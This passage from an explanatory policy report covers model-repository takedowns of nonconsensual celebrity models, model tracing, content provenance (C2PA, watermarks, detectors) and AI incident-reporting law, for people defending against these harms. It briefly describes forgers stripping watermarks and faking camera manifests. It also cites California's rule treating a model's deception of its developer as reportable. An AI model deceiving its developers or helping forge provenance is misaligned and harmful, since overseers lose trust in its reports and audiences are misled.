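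Banning accounts can achieve more than removing models one at a time, because a few people do much of the uploading. One user uploaded 975 of the celebrity models on Civitai, and three accounts published 52% of the compressed language models that 10a Labs counted. However, one of those accounts hosts more than 26,000 models, only 364 of which were in the count, so banning it would also remove a great deal of harmless material.

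A host's rules have to cover what a model is for as well as what its page displays. Civitai's old policy prohibited suggestive pictures of real people on the site but did not clearly prohibit models that could make them, so creators advertised their models with clothed examples. Hugging Face's policy was also ambiguous. Hawkins and colleagues thought it probably ruled out every model of a real person published without consent, while journalists at 404 Media later found no explicit ban on such models in it.

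### Civitai's ban and what followed

Under pressure from payment processors, Civitai first tried milder measures. It stopped creators from earning money on likenesses of real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Its card payment processor still decided to stop serving it from May 23, 2025, because of discomfort with explicit AI content, according to LA Weekly.

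On May 22, Civitai announced that it would remove every model and image of a real person, including harmless ones. Its announcement, *Policy Update* (2025), described this as a requirement for continuing talks with specialist payment companies. Uploaders would keep access to their files for a short period before deletion.

That period gave people time to save the models. Volunteers organised on the chat service Discord, and some shared software that moved models to Hugging Face in batches. In July, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that more than 5,000 had reappeared there under names such as "Test model". People could not have found them by searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name, but a separate website let users look up a deleted model and follow a link to its new location. Hugging Face did not respond to the journalists' questions.

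Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, so roughly one in ten was known to have reappeared on Hugging Face. Both numbers are minimums, and other copies may have moved to private channels. Still, the ban seems to have destroyed part of the supply. Maiberg (2025), in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, reported that archivers said many thousands of models could not be saved. The lost models may have accounted for a smaller share of downloads than their number suggests, because archivers had good reason to save popular models first.

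Many Civitai users moved to Tensor.Art, a similar site. It then restricted pornographic and celebrity models too, again because of payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Payment companies achieved in a few months what Civitai's own rules had not achieved in over two years. But they can cut off lawful material they dislike, and they have little influence over a site that takes no card payments.

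### Tracing a derivative model to its source

Hugging Face could have caught many of the renamed models by hash matching, which compares the hashes of new uploads with those of known files. Civitai published a hash for every model it hosted, and 404 Media used those hashes to find the copies. But hash matching fails once someone alters the file, even if they only compress the model. To recognise an altered copy, the operator has to work out which model it came from.

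The easiest way to identify an uncensored model is to read what its uploader declares. A model's page often names its parent model and the data used to modify that parent. Lin and colleagues used such declarations to map 17,104 language models, labelled about 1,200 they knew were uncensored, and trained software to infer the status of the rest. If a model's page says nothing about refusals but names an uncensored parent and a dataset of toxic examples, the model is probably uncensored. The method fails when an uploader omits this information or lies.

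Comparing weights does not depend on the uploader's honesty. Models trained separately start from different random numbers, so their weights end up largely unrelated, while a fine-tuned or compressed model stays much closer to its parent. Statistical tests can therefore estimate whether two models share an origin, and researchers have used these similarities to reconstruct family trees of models.

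A developer can also plant a fingerprint in a model before releasing it, such as an unusual response to a secret prompt or a faint pattern in the weights. If the same response or pattern turns up in another model, that model was probably derived from the first. These fingerprints identify the model, whereas the watermarks described earlier identify its output.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists current limits of these techniques. Compressing a model, training it further, merging it with another model or deleting some of its connections can make current watermarks undetectable. Researchers lack a standard test of which watermarks survive a realistic series of changes. Even the sturdier watermarks can fail when someone trains a new model to imitate the marked one, a process called distillation.

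Existing methods of tracing a model's origin by comparing weights mostly assume that each model has one parent, but people often merge several. These methods also struggle to link models with different internal designs, which can result from distillation, and cannot accurately measure how much each parent contributed. Tracing is even harder when an uploader deliberately disguises a model's origin.

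Checking uploads against removed models is also hard to do at scale. If a repository receives 1,000 models a day and has removed 5,000, comparing every upload with every removed model would take five million comparisons a day. The operator could rule out most pairs by checking size and design first, but Casper and colleagues consider continuous tracing across a whole repository beyond current methods and infrastructure.

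Proof of training is a method in which a developer uses cryptography to show how it trained a model, for example that it left out certain data. Producing such proofs for large models currently takes far too much computation.

Even perfect tracing would show only where a model came from. Most derivatives of a popular model are harmless, so the operator still has to find out what a particular one does. A close match with a model the operator has already removed is much stronger evidence of harm than being derived from the same original.

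### What the law prohibits

Britain has long made it a crime to make, share or possess indecent images of children, including realistic computer-made ones, but the law did not cover having a model built to produce them. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the UK government introduced in February 2025, was designed to close this gap. It makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a tool made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. In November 2025, the government proposed letting approved bodies, such as AI developers and child-protection charities, lawfully test whether models can create these images. An operator should check which provisions are in force, since British laws often take effect in stages.

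The offence covers possession, so a host that finds such a model should not keep a copy for researchers or pass it to another host. It should take legal advice, report the model to the authorities and keep only the hash for its blocklist.

The European Union has banned "nudifier" systems since December 2, 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two prohibitions to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. One covers systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio to show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material, with exceptions for some lawful work such as police investigations and safety testing.

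A provider breaks the new rules by putting on the market or into service a system intended to produce the banned material. It also breaks them if the system produces such material predictably and repeatedly, without significant technical modification, and lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent this and to correct misuse. Whether a correction is reasonable depends partly on how the provider released the system, and the regulation gives open-source release as an example. A user breaks the rules only by using a system in order to make such material, not by producing it accidentally.

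The ban on sexual images without consent is narrower than Civitai's policy. It does not cover cartoons, partly clothed pictures that reveal no intimate parts, or nude pictures of people who cannot be identified. An adapter that makes ordinary portraits of an actress is not banned merely because she did not agree to it.

The ban's effect on repositories is less clear. It applies to AI systems, and the AI Act treats a model as a component of a system. A working nudifier app is clearly a system, but an adapter, which does nothing until someone combines it with a larger model, may not be. The ban also covers those who put a system on the market, put it into service or use it, and does not mention sites that store other people's files. The EU's Digital Services Act separately requires those sites to have procedures for handling reports of illegal content. A cautious operator would remove adapters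 advertised for sexual images of real people without waiting for a court to decide whether the ban applies.

### Checking whether a removal worked

Before removing a model, an operator should record its hash, upload date and download count, and search other sites for copies. Otherwise, it cannot tell whether a copy it finds later was uploaded in response to the removal or was already there. Lin and colleagues found that 33% of the uncensored models they studied were also available on at least one of five other sites, mostly OpenCSG and ModelScope. Many smaller sites copy models from Hugging Face to attract users, so a removed model may remain available even if nobody deliberately saved it.

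The celebrity models on Civitai had already averaged about 430 downloads each by the end of 2024, months before the ban. Some of those were repeat downloads, but anyone who kept a copy can upload the model again. If most removals happen after hundreds of downloads, the operator should put more effort into screening uploads.

After the removal, the operator should check for re-uploads several times, perhaps after a day, a week, a month and three months. It should search by hash and, where it can, by comparing weights. A search by name alone would have found almost none of the Civitai models that had reached Hugging Face.

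Downloads of the surviving copies matter more than the number of copies. Suppose an operator removes 100 models that together had 40,000 downloads a month, and three months later ten of them are back, with 12,000 downloads a month. The number of available models has fallen by 90%, but downloads on the site have fallen by only 70%. If monthly downloads on other sites rose by 20,000, the total has fallen by only 20%. Some of the change may have other causes, so it helps to compare the figures with those for similar models that stayed up.

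Models can remain available elsewhere after the account that published them disappears from a repository. One account that had published 936 compressed language models vanished from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data. The company reports that copies persist elsewhere, though it does not say how many. When an account's models are removed, the repository's operator should send the hashes of the files to the sites that mirror its models and ask them to remove their copies too. Some may cooperate. OpenCSG and WiseModel promised to improve their services when Lin and colleagues shared their findings with the hosts they had studied.

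## Labelling content and checking its origin

Pictures people have already made with a model remain after it is removed. People who see one of those pictures, or a real photo that someone calls fake, need a way to check where the image came from. A camera or program can attach a signed record to the file, an AI company can hide a watermark in the content, and a detector can look for traces that generation leaves.

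Ordinary phones and photo editors now use AI for routine corrections, so whether AI was involved is often the wrong question. Paquin (2025), in *Where are you from*, prefers to ask where a file came from, who made it and how, and what has happened to it since. A signed record can provide all of this information if it survives. Watermarks and detectors usually indicate only whether AI was involved.

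### Content Credentials

Content Credentials are signed provenance records in an open format. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains the format. It was formed in 2021 from two projects, one led by Adobe and the other by Microsoft and the BBC. *Content Credentials* (Wersényi and Koech, 2026) describes the format's parts. Suppose a news photographer photographs a flood with a camera that supports the format, and an editor later crops the picture.

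1. The camera writes a set of statements about the picture, called assertions. These can include the camera model, the time, the place and the fact that the picture came through a lens.
2. The camera computes a hash of the image data and stores it as another assertion.
3. The camera ties the assertions together in a claim and signs the claim with a private key. A certificate names the signer, often the maker of the camera or software.
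4. A time-stamping service adds a signed date, which proves that the signature existed by then.
5. The assertions, claim and signature form a package called a manifest. The camera puts this in the image file or stores it elsewhere with a link.
6. When the editor crops the picture, the editing program writes a second manifest. It records the crop, contains a hash of the new version and refers back to the camera's manifest. The chain of manifests is the edit history.
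7. A viewer's software recomputes the hash, checks the signatures and looks for the signer on a list of trusted ones.

As with a signed model, a valid signature proves only that someone used the signer's key and that the file has not changed since, as the ACLU, an American civil liberties group, explains. Fstoppers' *What Is Truth in a Post-Photography World?* gives the example of a photograph of a staged scene, which misleads even though its signature is genuine.

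The signing process can also fail. Nikon added Content Credentials to its Z6 III camera in August 2025, then discovered a flaw in the signing. It revoked the certificates and suspended the service, which it had not restored by early 2026. Revoking the certificates was the right response, but it also hurt honest photographers who had relied on them.

Microsoft researchers see devices such as news cameras as the weak link in media authentication. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably*, they fully trust results only when a secure cloud service both creates and signs the media. A news camera can't meet that condition, so a newsroom has to accept some risk that an attacker has tampered with the device.

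Researchers have also challenged the standard itself. Rubin Lake's *Digital Provenance*, a consultancy's review, cites a formal analysis that found the current C2PA specifications fail to meet their own security goals. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) analysed both the standard and its implementation. Krawetz also created a rival standard, SEAL, according to Melcher System's *Securing the Visual Record*. He therefore has a stake in the argument, but other experts can check the analysis.

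### Watermarks

A screenshot of an image doesn't keep its Content Credentials, because they are attached to the file rather than the picture, as the Office of Research Integrity's *Forensic Tools for Content Provenance* points out. A watermark is part of the picture, so it is more likely to survive. An AI company's software adds one by making faint changes across the image that encode a pattern of bits. A detector that knows the pattern reads the bits back and counts how many match.

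A watermark detector's error rates depend on how many matching bits it requires to report a watermark. Suppose a watermark has 100 bits. In an unmarked image, each bit has a 50% chance of matching, so the detector finds about 50 matches. If the company sets the threshold at 75, the detector will wrongly flag about one in 3.5 million unmarked images.

Compression, cropping and filters damage the pattern. If the detector still has an 80% chance of reading each bit correctly, it catches about 91% of marked images. If that chance falls to 70%, it catches about 16%. The company could lower the threshold to 65 matches and catch about 88% of those badly damaged images, but it would then wrongly flag about one unmarked image in 570. These figures assume that errors in different bits are unrelated. A company that advertises a detection rate should also give the false-alarm rate and describe what its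 testers did to the images first.

Text has less room for a hidden pattern. One common method uses a secret key to favour certain words as the model writes, then checks whether a passage contains more of those words than chance would explain. A short passage gives too little evidence, and a thorough paraphrase removes the pattern. Anthropic has started to watermark text because of EU rules. In *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, Masnick (2026) objects that a mark meaning only "some AI was used" puts a non-native speaker who wanted help with English in the same category as a fraudster.

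A watermark can also help recover a lost Content Credential. The Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-founded group that promotes the format, calls this a durable credential. Its article *The three pillars of provenance that make up durable Content Credentials* explains that the watermark holds an identifier, which software can use to look up a stored copy of the record after a website has removed the original. *Content Credentials*, guidance from the US National Security Agency and allied agencies, adds a fingerprint computed from the content, so that software can also find the record by matching the fingerprint.

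### Detectors

A detector can assess an image without the cooperation of whoever made it. Developers train a model on many real and generated images until it can tell them apart, and the model then gives each new image a score. It works best on images from generators similar to those represented in the training data.

OpenAI's first detector for DALL-E 3 images worked well only on images from that model. *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* reported in 2024 that, in internal tests, the detector recognised about 98% of DALL-E 3 images and wrongly flagged under 0.5% of images not made by AI. But it flagged only about 5–10% of images from other companies' models. If 100 of 10,000 images came from DALL-E 3 and the rest were not made by AI, the detector would raise about 98 correct alerts and up to 50 false ones. If the 100 came from other companies' models instead, it would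 catch only five to ten of them, and most of its alerts could be wrong.

Newer tools are still easy to fool. In August 2026 Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, looked for detectors from thirteen AI companies. It found detectors from six of them and fooled all but one.

### What survives an open-weight release

| Method | Who has to cooperate | After an open-weight release |
|---|---|---|
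| Signed photograph | Whoever takes, edits and publishes it | Works as before |
| Signed record on AI output | Whoever runs the generator | Users can leave it out |
| Watermark added after generation | Whoever runs the generator | Users can skip the step |
| Watermark trained into the weights | The developer, before release | Further training can remove it |
| Detector | Nobody | Still usable, but a modified model may leave unfamiliar traces |

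Signing genuine photographs still works when forgers have open-weight models, because they lack the news agency's signing key. Wersényi and Koech say this approach moves the burden of proof from the audience to the producer. The producer has to do extra work, and the proof is useful only to people who know to look for it.

Marks on AI output are still useful because many people will use a convenient hosted service even when an unmarked alternative exists. They will identify a lot of casual AI content and some careless deception. A determined forger will pick a generator that adds no mark, so for the images that matter most, a missing mark is very weak evidence that they are authentic.

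### Checking one image

Someone who needs to check an image, such as a reporter with an unexplained picture of the flood, could proceed as follows.

1. Get the file from as close to its source as possible. Copies from social media have often lost their metadata. Keep an unaltered copy and note where and when it turned up.
2. Open it in a Content Credentials verifier, and look at who signed it as well as whether the signature is valid. For a sensitive picture, use a program that works offline, because uploading the file gives somebody else a copy.
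3. Read the edit history and compare any previews of earlier versions. Removing a speck of dust and adding a person may both count as AI edits. For this reason, Microsoft recommends that platforms show exactly where an edit occurred.
4. Run the watermark checkers that AI companies provide. A checker may recognise only its own company's marks.
5. Compare the results of the credential and watermark checks.
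6. If the origin is still unclear, try a detector. Test it first on images of known origin that have gone through similar compression.
7. Investigate the scene. Search for older copies, compare the buildings and weather with other sources, and contact the person who took the picture.

| Result | What it allows one to conclude | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Valid record from a trusted signer | That signer's key signed this version, and nobody has changed it since | Whether the scene was staged or the device was compromised |
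| Valid record from an unfamiliar signer | The file has not changed since signing | Whether the signer is honest |
| Hash does not match | The file changed after signing | Whether the change altered the meaning |
| Expired or revoked certificate | The signature needs other support | Whether the picture is genuine |
| No record | Nothing | Everything about its origin |
| AI watermark | That company's system probably made or edited the picture | How much AI changed, and whether someone forged the mark |
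| No watermark | The checker found no mark it could read | Whether another generator made it, or someone removed a mark |
| High detector score | The picture deserves a closer look | How often the detector is wrong on pictures like this |

The fifth step matters because a picture can pass two checks that contradict each other. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, demonstrated images with both a valid C2PA manifest that named a human author and a watermark that identified the same pixels as AI-generated. The origin is unresolved when the results conflict, but the checks are independent, so a person who stopped after the first would reach the wrong conclusion with some confidence.

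Attackers can exploit these checks to pass off fake content as real or to discredit real content. The Decoder describes a forger who strips the watermark and manifest from an AI image and adds a fake camera manifest, which a verifier without a reliable list of trusted signers would accept. To discredit a real photo, attackers might run it through an AI editor that changes a trivial detail, so that the file gets an accurate but misleading AI label.

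### How much content carries a record

Very few images on the web have Content Credentials. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for news media, checks images that it collects from websites around the world. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) reports that by July 1, 2026, the council had found credentials on 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22%. Thirteen of the credentials were valid, one was on an image that had changed after signing, and one had an expired certificate.

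Even that small number overstates how widely the system is used, because four of the 15 images came from IPTC's own site. OpenAI had signed six, Adobe three and Canva, a design service, two. No camera maker was among the signers, though an Adobe program may have added its signature to an earlier camera record. The crawl also can't distinguish photographs that never had a credential from those that lost it before reaching the website.

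PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* reported in June 2025 that camera makers were waiting for publishers to adopt C2PA Content Credentials, while publishers were waiting for camera makers. Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones added credentials only to pictures with AI edits, not to ordinary photos. Participants at a June 2026 journalism workshop also found the standard hard to use in practice because it affects every step of producing a story, according to Tech Policy Press' *What it now takes to establish a fact*.

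PetaPixel looks forward to people distrusting any picture without a credential. At present, that would mean distrusting more than 99% of the images in IPTC's crawl.

Social media platforms do better at labelling AI content, but only in easy cases. Indicator published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube for its first audit in autumn 2025. The platforms correctly labelled 169, about a third.

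The second audit, Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* (March 2026), used more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that had not improved since the first audit.

Much of the failure came from incompatible formats. IPTC (2026) found that Meta recorded the AI origin of its images in an older type of photo metadata, while Google and OpenAI used different versions of C2PA. LinkedIn read C2PA but not the older format, so it recognised everything from Google and OpenAI but nothing from Meta. Pinterest read both formats but could not interpret Google's more complex records. Instagram appeared to read only the older format. IPTC recommends that every generator record AI origin in both formats,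 which would be much easier than developing a better watermark.

The audit tested companies that had promised to label AI content, and the uploader did nothing to hide where the content came from. The platforms would presumably label a smaller share of deliberate fakes.

*The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*, from the Content Authenticity Initiative, is much more optimistic. It reports more than 6,000 members, support for Content Credentials in Google's Pixel 10 phone and a professional Sony video camera, and a new programme that checks whether products follow the standard. This is real progress in creating credentials, but not evidence of how many reach readers. Meta is on C2PA's steering committee, yet Indicator found that it did not seem to attach Content Credentials to images and videos from meta.ai. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, acknowledged after the first audit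 that many platforms read the records without always showing them to users.

Rubin Lake cites a June 2026 test in which only three of nine major platforms accepted signed files automatically. It also cites a RAND commentary, *Overpromising on Digital Provenance and Security*, which warns against promising more security than provenance can deliver. IPTC's results support that caution for anyone planning to rely on credentials now.

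### How losses add up along the chain

A label helps only if every step before it works. Consider a hypothetical set of 1,000 items. Their creators sign 40% of them, which gives 400 signed items. Half of those keep the record on the way to a platform, leaving 200, and the platform displays a label on half of these, leaving 100. If a typical viewer notices 30% of the labels, the labels can affect how that viewer judges 30 items, or 3% of the total:

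0.40 × 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.03

The result would rise to only 7.5% if every creator signed, but to 12% if platforms kept and displayed every record they received, with no change in signing. With these numbers, pressing platforms to do so would achieve more than campaigning to sell more signing cameras.

The calculation treats the steps as independent and all items as equally important. A platform that keeps records may also be more likely to display them, which would raise the result. Deceptive items are less likely than others to carry an honest record, so the share of harmful fakes that a label affects is probably below 3%. An organisation can measure its own chain by sending a few hundred signed test files through its normal publishing process and counting how many records survive each step.

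### What labels do to belief

Viewers who notice a label may still misunderstand it. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) showed social media content with provenance information to 595 people in the United States and Britain. The information often made them doubt deceptive media, especially when it showed that someone had combined several images. But when the provenance record was incomplete or invalid, some participants also stopped believing honest media. They tended to confuse the reliability of the record with the truth of the content.

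Labels can also change how people judge items that don't have one. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) called this *The Implied Truth Effect*. In one of their experiments, people who saw no warnings were willing to share about 30% of false headlines. When some false headlines carried warnings, people were willing to share about 16% of those, but about 36% of the false headlines without warnings. They seemed to assume that someone had checked the unmarked headlines. Marking true headlines as true removed this side effect, and willingness to share unmarked false headlines fell to about 27%.

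Those were fact-checkers' warnings that a story is false. An AI label doesn't mean that, and its effect is weaker. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated, Even if True or Human-Made*, ran experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An AI label reduced belief in headlines and willingness to share them, whether they were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. Participants assumed that an AI had written the whole article, so the researchers suggest explaining what the label means.

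All three studies asked people to judge items in a survey, where labels are easier to notice than in a fast-moving feed. They still give good reason to worry about partial labelling. If a platform labels two-thirds of AI images, users may mistake the rest for photographs. Maurice Jakesch, a computational social scientist quoted by IPTC, warns that inconsistent labels may have unexpected consequences for trust online.

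Precise wording should help. "OpenAI's image tool made this picture" gives a viewer more information than Instagram's badge, which says content "may have been modified with AI". A platform should also avoid marking a picture as suspicious just because it has no provenance record. Instagram has added an optional label that creators can apply to themselves, according to EMARKETER's *Instagram’s optional AI creator tags offer voluntary disclosure amid detection gaps*, but people who want to deceive won't use it.

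### The cost to privacy

A record that proves where a photograph came from can expose the person who took it. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* found that the metadata can include the creator's identity and location, and the time of each change. C2PA (2025) intends adoption to be optional, and its specifications let users redact some of this information. But World Privacy Forum points out that products may not follow the guidance on consent, and that users can't redact every type of data. In its own assessment of possible harms, C2PA accepts that redacted information may sometimes remain accessible and that governments could misuse the system.

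Masnick describes a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary filmmaker uses editing software that writes Content Credentials, because her distributors require it. She gave her name, email address and country when she installed the software. She then films evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to send it anonymously to investigative reporters. If the software has put her details in the file's record, the footage could identify her, even though she used no AI.

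Deleting an image's metadata may no longer protect an anonymous source. A durable credential includes a watermark in the picture itself, so that provenance survives when platforms strip the metadata, and that watermark can lead back to a stored copy of the source's record. A newsroom that receives such an image should check for both a manifest and a watermark, keep the original offline, and publish a copy signed in its own name that does not link to the source's record.

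Creators who leave out their details for safety may also lose credibility. World Privacy Forum warns that systems built on C2PA may treat missing metadata as a reason to trust content less. Camera and software makers can reduce this problem by letting an organisation sign on behalf of its staff, and by leaving out names and exact locations unless the user adds them.

### What the law requires

| Date | Duty |
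|---|---|
| September 1, 2025 | China: AI services must label their output, and platforms must check for labels |
| August 2, 2026 | EU: providers of new generative systems must mark output, and deployers must disclose deepfakes |
| August 2, 2026 | California: large AI providers must mark images, video and audio |
| December 2, 2026 | EU: the marking duty extends to systems already on the market before August 2 |
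| January 1, 2027 | California: large platforms must show provenance data |
| January 1, 2028 | California: makers of new cameras and phones must offer to include it |

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act divides the work of labelling between providers, who supply AI systems, and deployers, who use them professionally. The 2026 amendments gave older systems until December 2 to comply with the marking duty. They took effect on July 27, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the amended text.

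A provider must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form software can read, and make the output detectable as AI-generated. Its method must be effective, compatible with other systems, robust and reliable, as far as technology and cost allow. The duty does not cover tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially change the user's input. Guidance from the European Commission also exempts computer code, translations and short outputs such as captions, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*.

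A deployer must tell people that an image, recording or video is a deepfake no later than when they first see or hear it. For evidently artistic or satirical work, the deployer can do this in a way that does not spoil the work. The deployer must also disclose that a text is AI-written if it informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

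The Commission approved the content of its guidelines on July 20, 2026. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) explains that the guidelines apply only after formal adoption in all EU languages, but the duties themselves took effect on August 2. A voluntary code of practice requires providers to use several layers of marking, and companies that sign it can use it to demonstrate compliance. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine for breaking the rules at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

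Article 50 does not specify whether a social network must keep or display the marks. In the hypothetical chain above, the article would increase signing but would not change the two steps that platforms control.

California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in 2025, requires AI providers with more than a million monthly users to put hidden marks in AI-generated images, video and audio, offer users a visible label, and provide a free tool for detecting the provider's own output. From 2027, it also requires large platforms to detect provenance data that follows a widely used standard, show it to users and avoid knowingly removing it. Requirements for camera and phone makers begin in 2028.

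China introduced rules in 2025 that require both visible and technical labels on certain AI-generated text, images, audio and video, as Veridian Software's *AI Transparency Is Becoming Law. Provenance Is the Bigger Opportunity* notes. Platforms must check for the technical label and tell users when they find one. If they find no label but detect signs of AI generation, they must mark the item as suspected AI content. This last rule covers unlabelled fakes that the EU's approach misses, but it makes users depend on detectors, which produce false alarms.

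Supporters see these laws as the best chance of making provenance common. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a fake recording spread in which a leading candidate seemed to discuss rigging the vote. Katz (2026), who works for the provenance company Encypher, argues in *AI content must now carry a label* that provenance metadata might have reduced the harm. Whoever made the fake had every reason to avoid a tool that would mark it, so the argument is strongest if broadcasters and candidates sign genuine recordings and journalists can quickly check a suspicious one against them.

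These laws are hardest to apply to open-weight models. The AI Act's exemption for open-source systems does not extend to Article 50, so the provider of an open-source image generator must still mark its output. It is less clear whether a developer that publishes only the weights has this duty, because weights alone, like an adapter, may not count as an AI system. A person who removes the mark for personal, non-professional use is not a deployer under the Act, so the Act does not require them to disclose a deepfake.

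California puts some responsibility on model repositories instead. From January 2027, a site that offers generative systems for download must not knowingly offer one that doesn't add the required marks. A repository will therefore need to know whether each image generator it hosts marks its output, although users will still be able to remove the marking function after they download the generator.

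## Reporting AI incidents to authorities and to others who need to know

The people who first see an AI system cause harm usually can't prevent the same harm elsewhere. A hospital may discover that its software missed an emergency, but only the maker can correct the software, and other hospitals using it won't know about the problem unless somebody tells them.

In an invented case, a hospital in the EU uses AI software for triage, sorting arriving patients by urgency. On March 1, 2028, the software rates a man with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as low risk. He waits for hours and dies the next day. On March 6, a doctor reviewing the death notices the rating.

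### Is it a serious incident?

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, calls an event an AI incident if an AI system led to actual harm and an AI hazard if it only could have. The EU's AI Act requires reports on a narrower group of events. Article 3(49), in the amended text from Osborne Clarke, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to:

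- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health,
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure,
- a breach of EU obligations meant to protect fundamental rights, or
- serious harm to property or the environment.

If a nurse had spotted the wrong rating in time, the event would have been a hazard under the OECD's definition, and the Act would not have required a report.

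The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* explains how to apply the definition. The software's error counts as a cause if the harm would probably not have happened without it, even if a human decision intervened. One example is a system that wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, so that a doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify. Serious harm to health includes an injury that puts someone in hospital or prolongs a hospital stay. Harm does not count if it resulted from a use of the system that nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

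The draft reads some of the other categories narrowly. A disruption is irreversible if, for example, a hospital permanently loses patient records, but probably not if it can restore them from backups. A breach of fundamental rights is reportable only if it interferes significantly with those rights on a large scale, as when recruitment software excludes candidates because of their ethnicity. The Act itself sets no such limit, so a cautious company might report smaller breaches too.

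The Act required the Commission to issue this guidance by August 2, 2025. The Commission published the draft on September 26 and invited comments until November 7 (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The draft isn't binding, and several of its lists of examples are unfinished.

### Who reports, to whom and by when

Article 73 gives the main duty to report incidents to the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that sells it. High-risk systems are those the Act lists as especially consequential, including systems for triaging emergency patients. The provider reports to the national product safety regulator (the market surveillance authority) in the country where the incident occurred. If the same company made both the system and the general-purpose model inside it, it usually reports to the Commission's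 AI Office instead.

The hospital, as the deployer, must immediately tell the provider, then any importer or distributor and the authority. Under the draft guidance, "immediately" means within 24 hours.

The provider must report as soon as it establishes a link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. For a death, suspicion is enough. The Act also sets outer limits, counted from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident:

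- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a serious incident that also breaks EU law across several countries,
- ten days for a death, and
- 15 days for any other serious incident.

The provider can meet the deadline with an incomplete report and send the rest later. This matters most for the two-day limit, because finding out whether a disruption is irreversible can take longer than two days.

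### When the EU duty takes effect

Providers seem to have no enforceable duty to report incidents under Article 73 before December 2027. The article applies from August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the 2026 amending regulation postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Those rules apply from December 2, 2027, to systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as triage, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts.

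Older systems may remain exempt for longer, because the rules cover a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not their design changes. A private hospital that installed the triage software in November 2027 could therefore be outside the rules in 2028, while a neighbouring hospital using a product launched two months later would be covered.

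### Four sets of rules compared

In July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California and New York have since passed laws on frontier models, which they define mainly by the very large amount of computation used to train them.

The EU has separate rules for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones. Article 55 of the AI Act requires their providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines in days.

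| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | EU code for general-purpose models | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Provider of a high-risk system | Signatory whose model poses systemic risk | Developer of a frontier model | Large developer of frontier models |
| What triggers a report | The four kinds of harm in Article 3(49) | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | Death or injury from loss of control or from stolen or altered weights; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer by its model | Largely as in California |
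| To whom | National authority or AI Office | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | 2, 10 or 15 days | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Start | In practice, December 2, 2027 | Legal duty since August 2, 2025; fines possible since August 2, 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
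| The triage death | Report by March 16, 2028 | Ten days after the model's developer learns of its role | No report | Probably no report |

The five-day limit in the code applies to cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights. New York amended its law before it took effect, and either state could change its rules, so a company should check the current text before relying on these deadlines.

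In the triage case, the hospital becomes aware on March 6 and must tell the provider by March 7. If the provider counts ten days from the hospital's discovery, its report is due on March 16. The wording is unclear, and the provider could argue that its ten days started a day later, but the earlier date is safer. For a second patient who survived after emergency surgery, the provider would have until March 21. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report, so a report received on March 16 would require measures by March 23.

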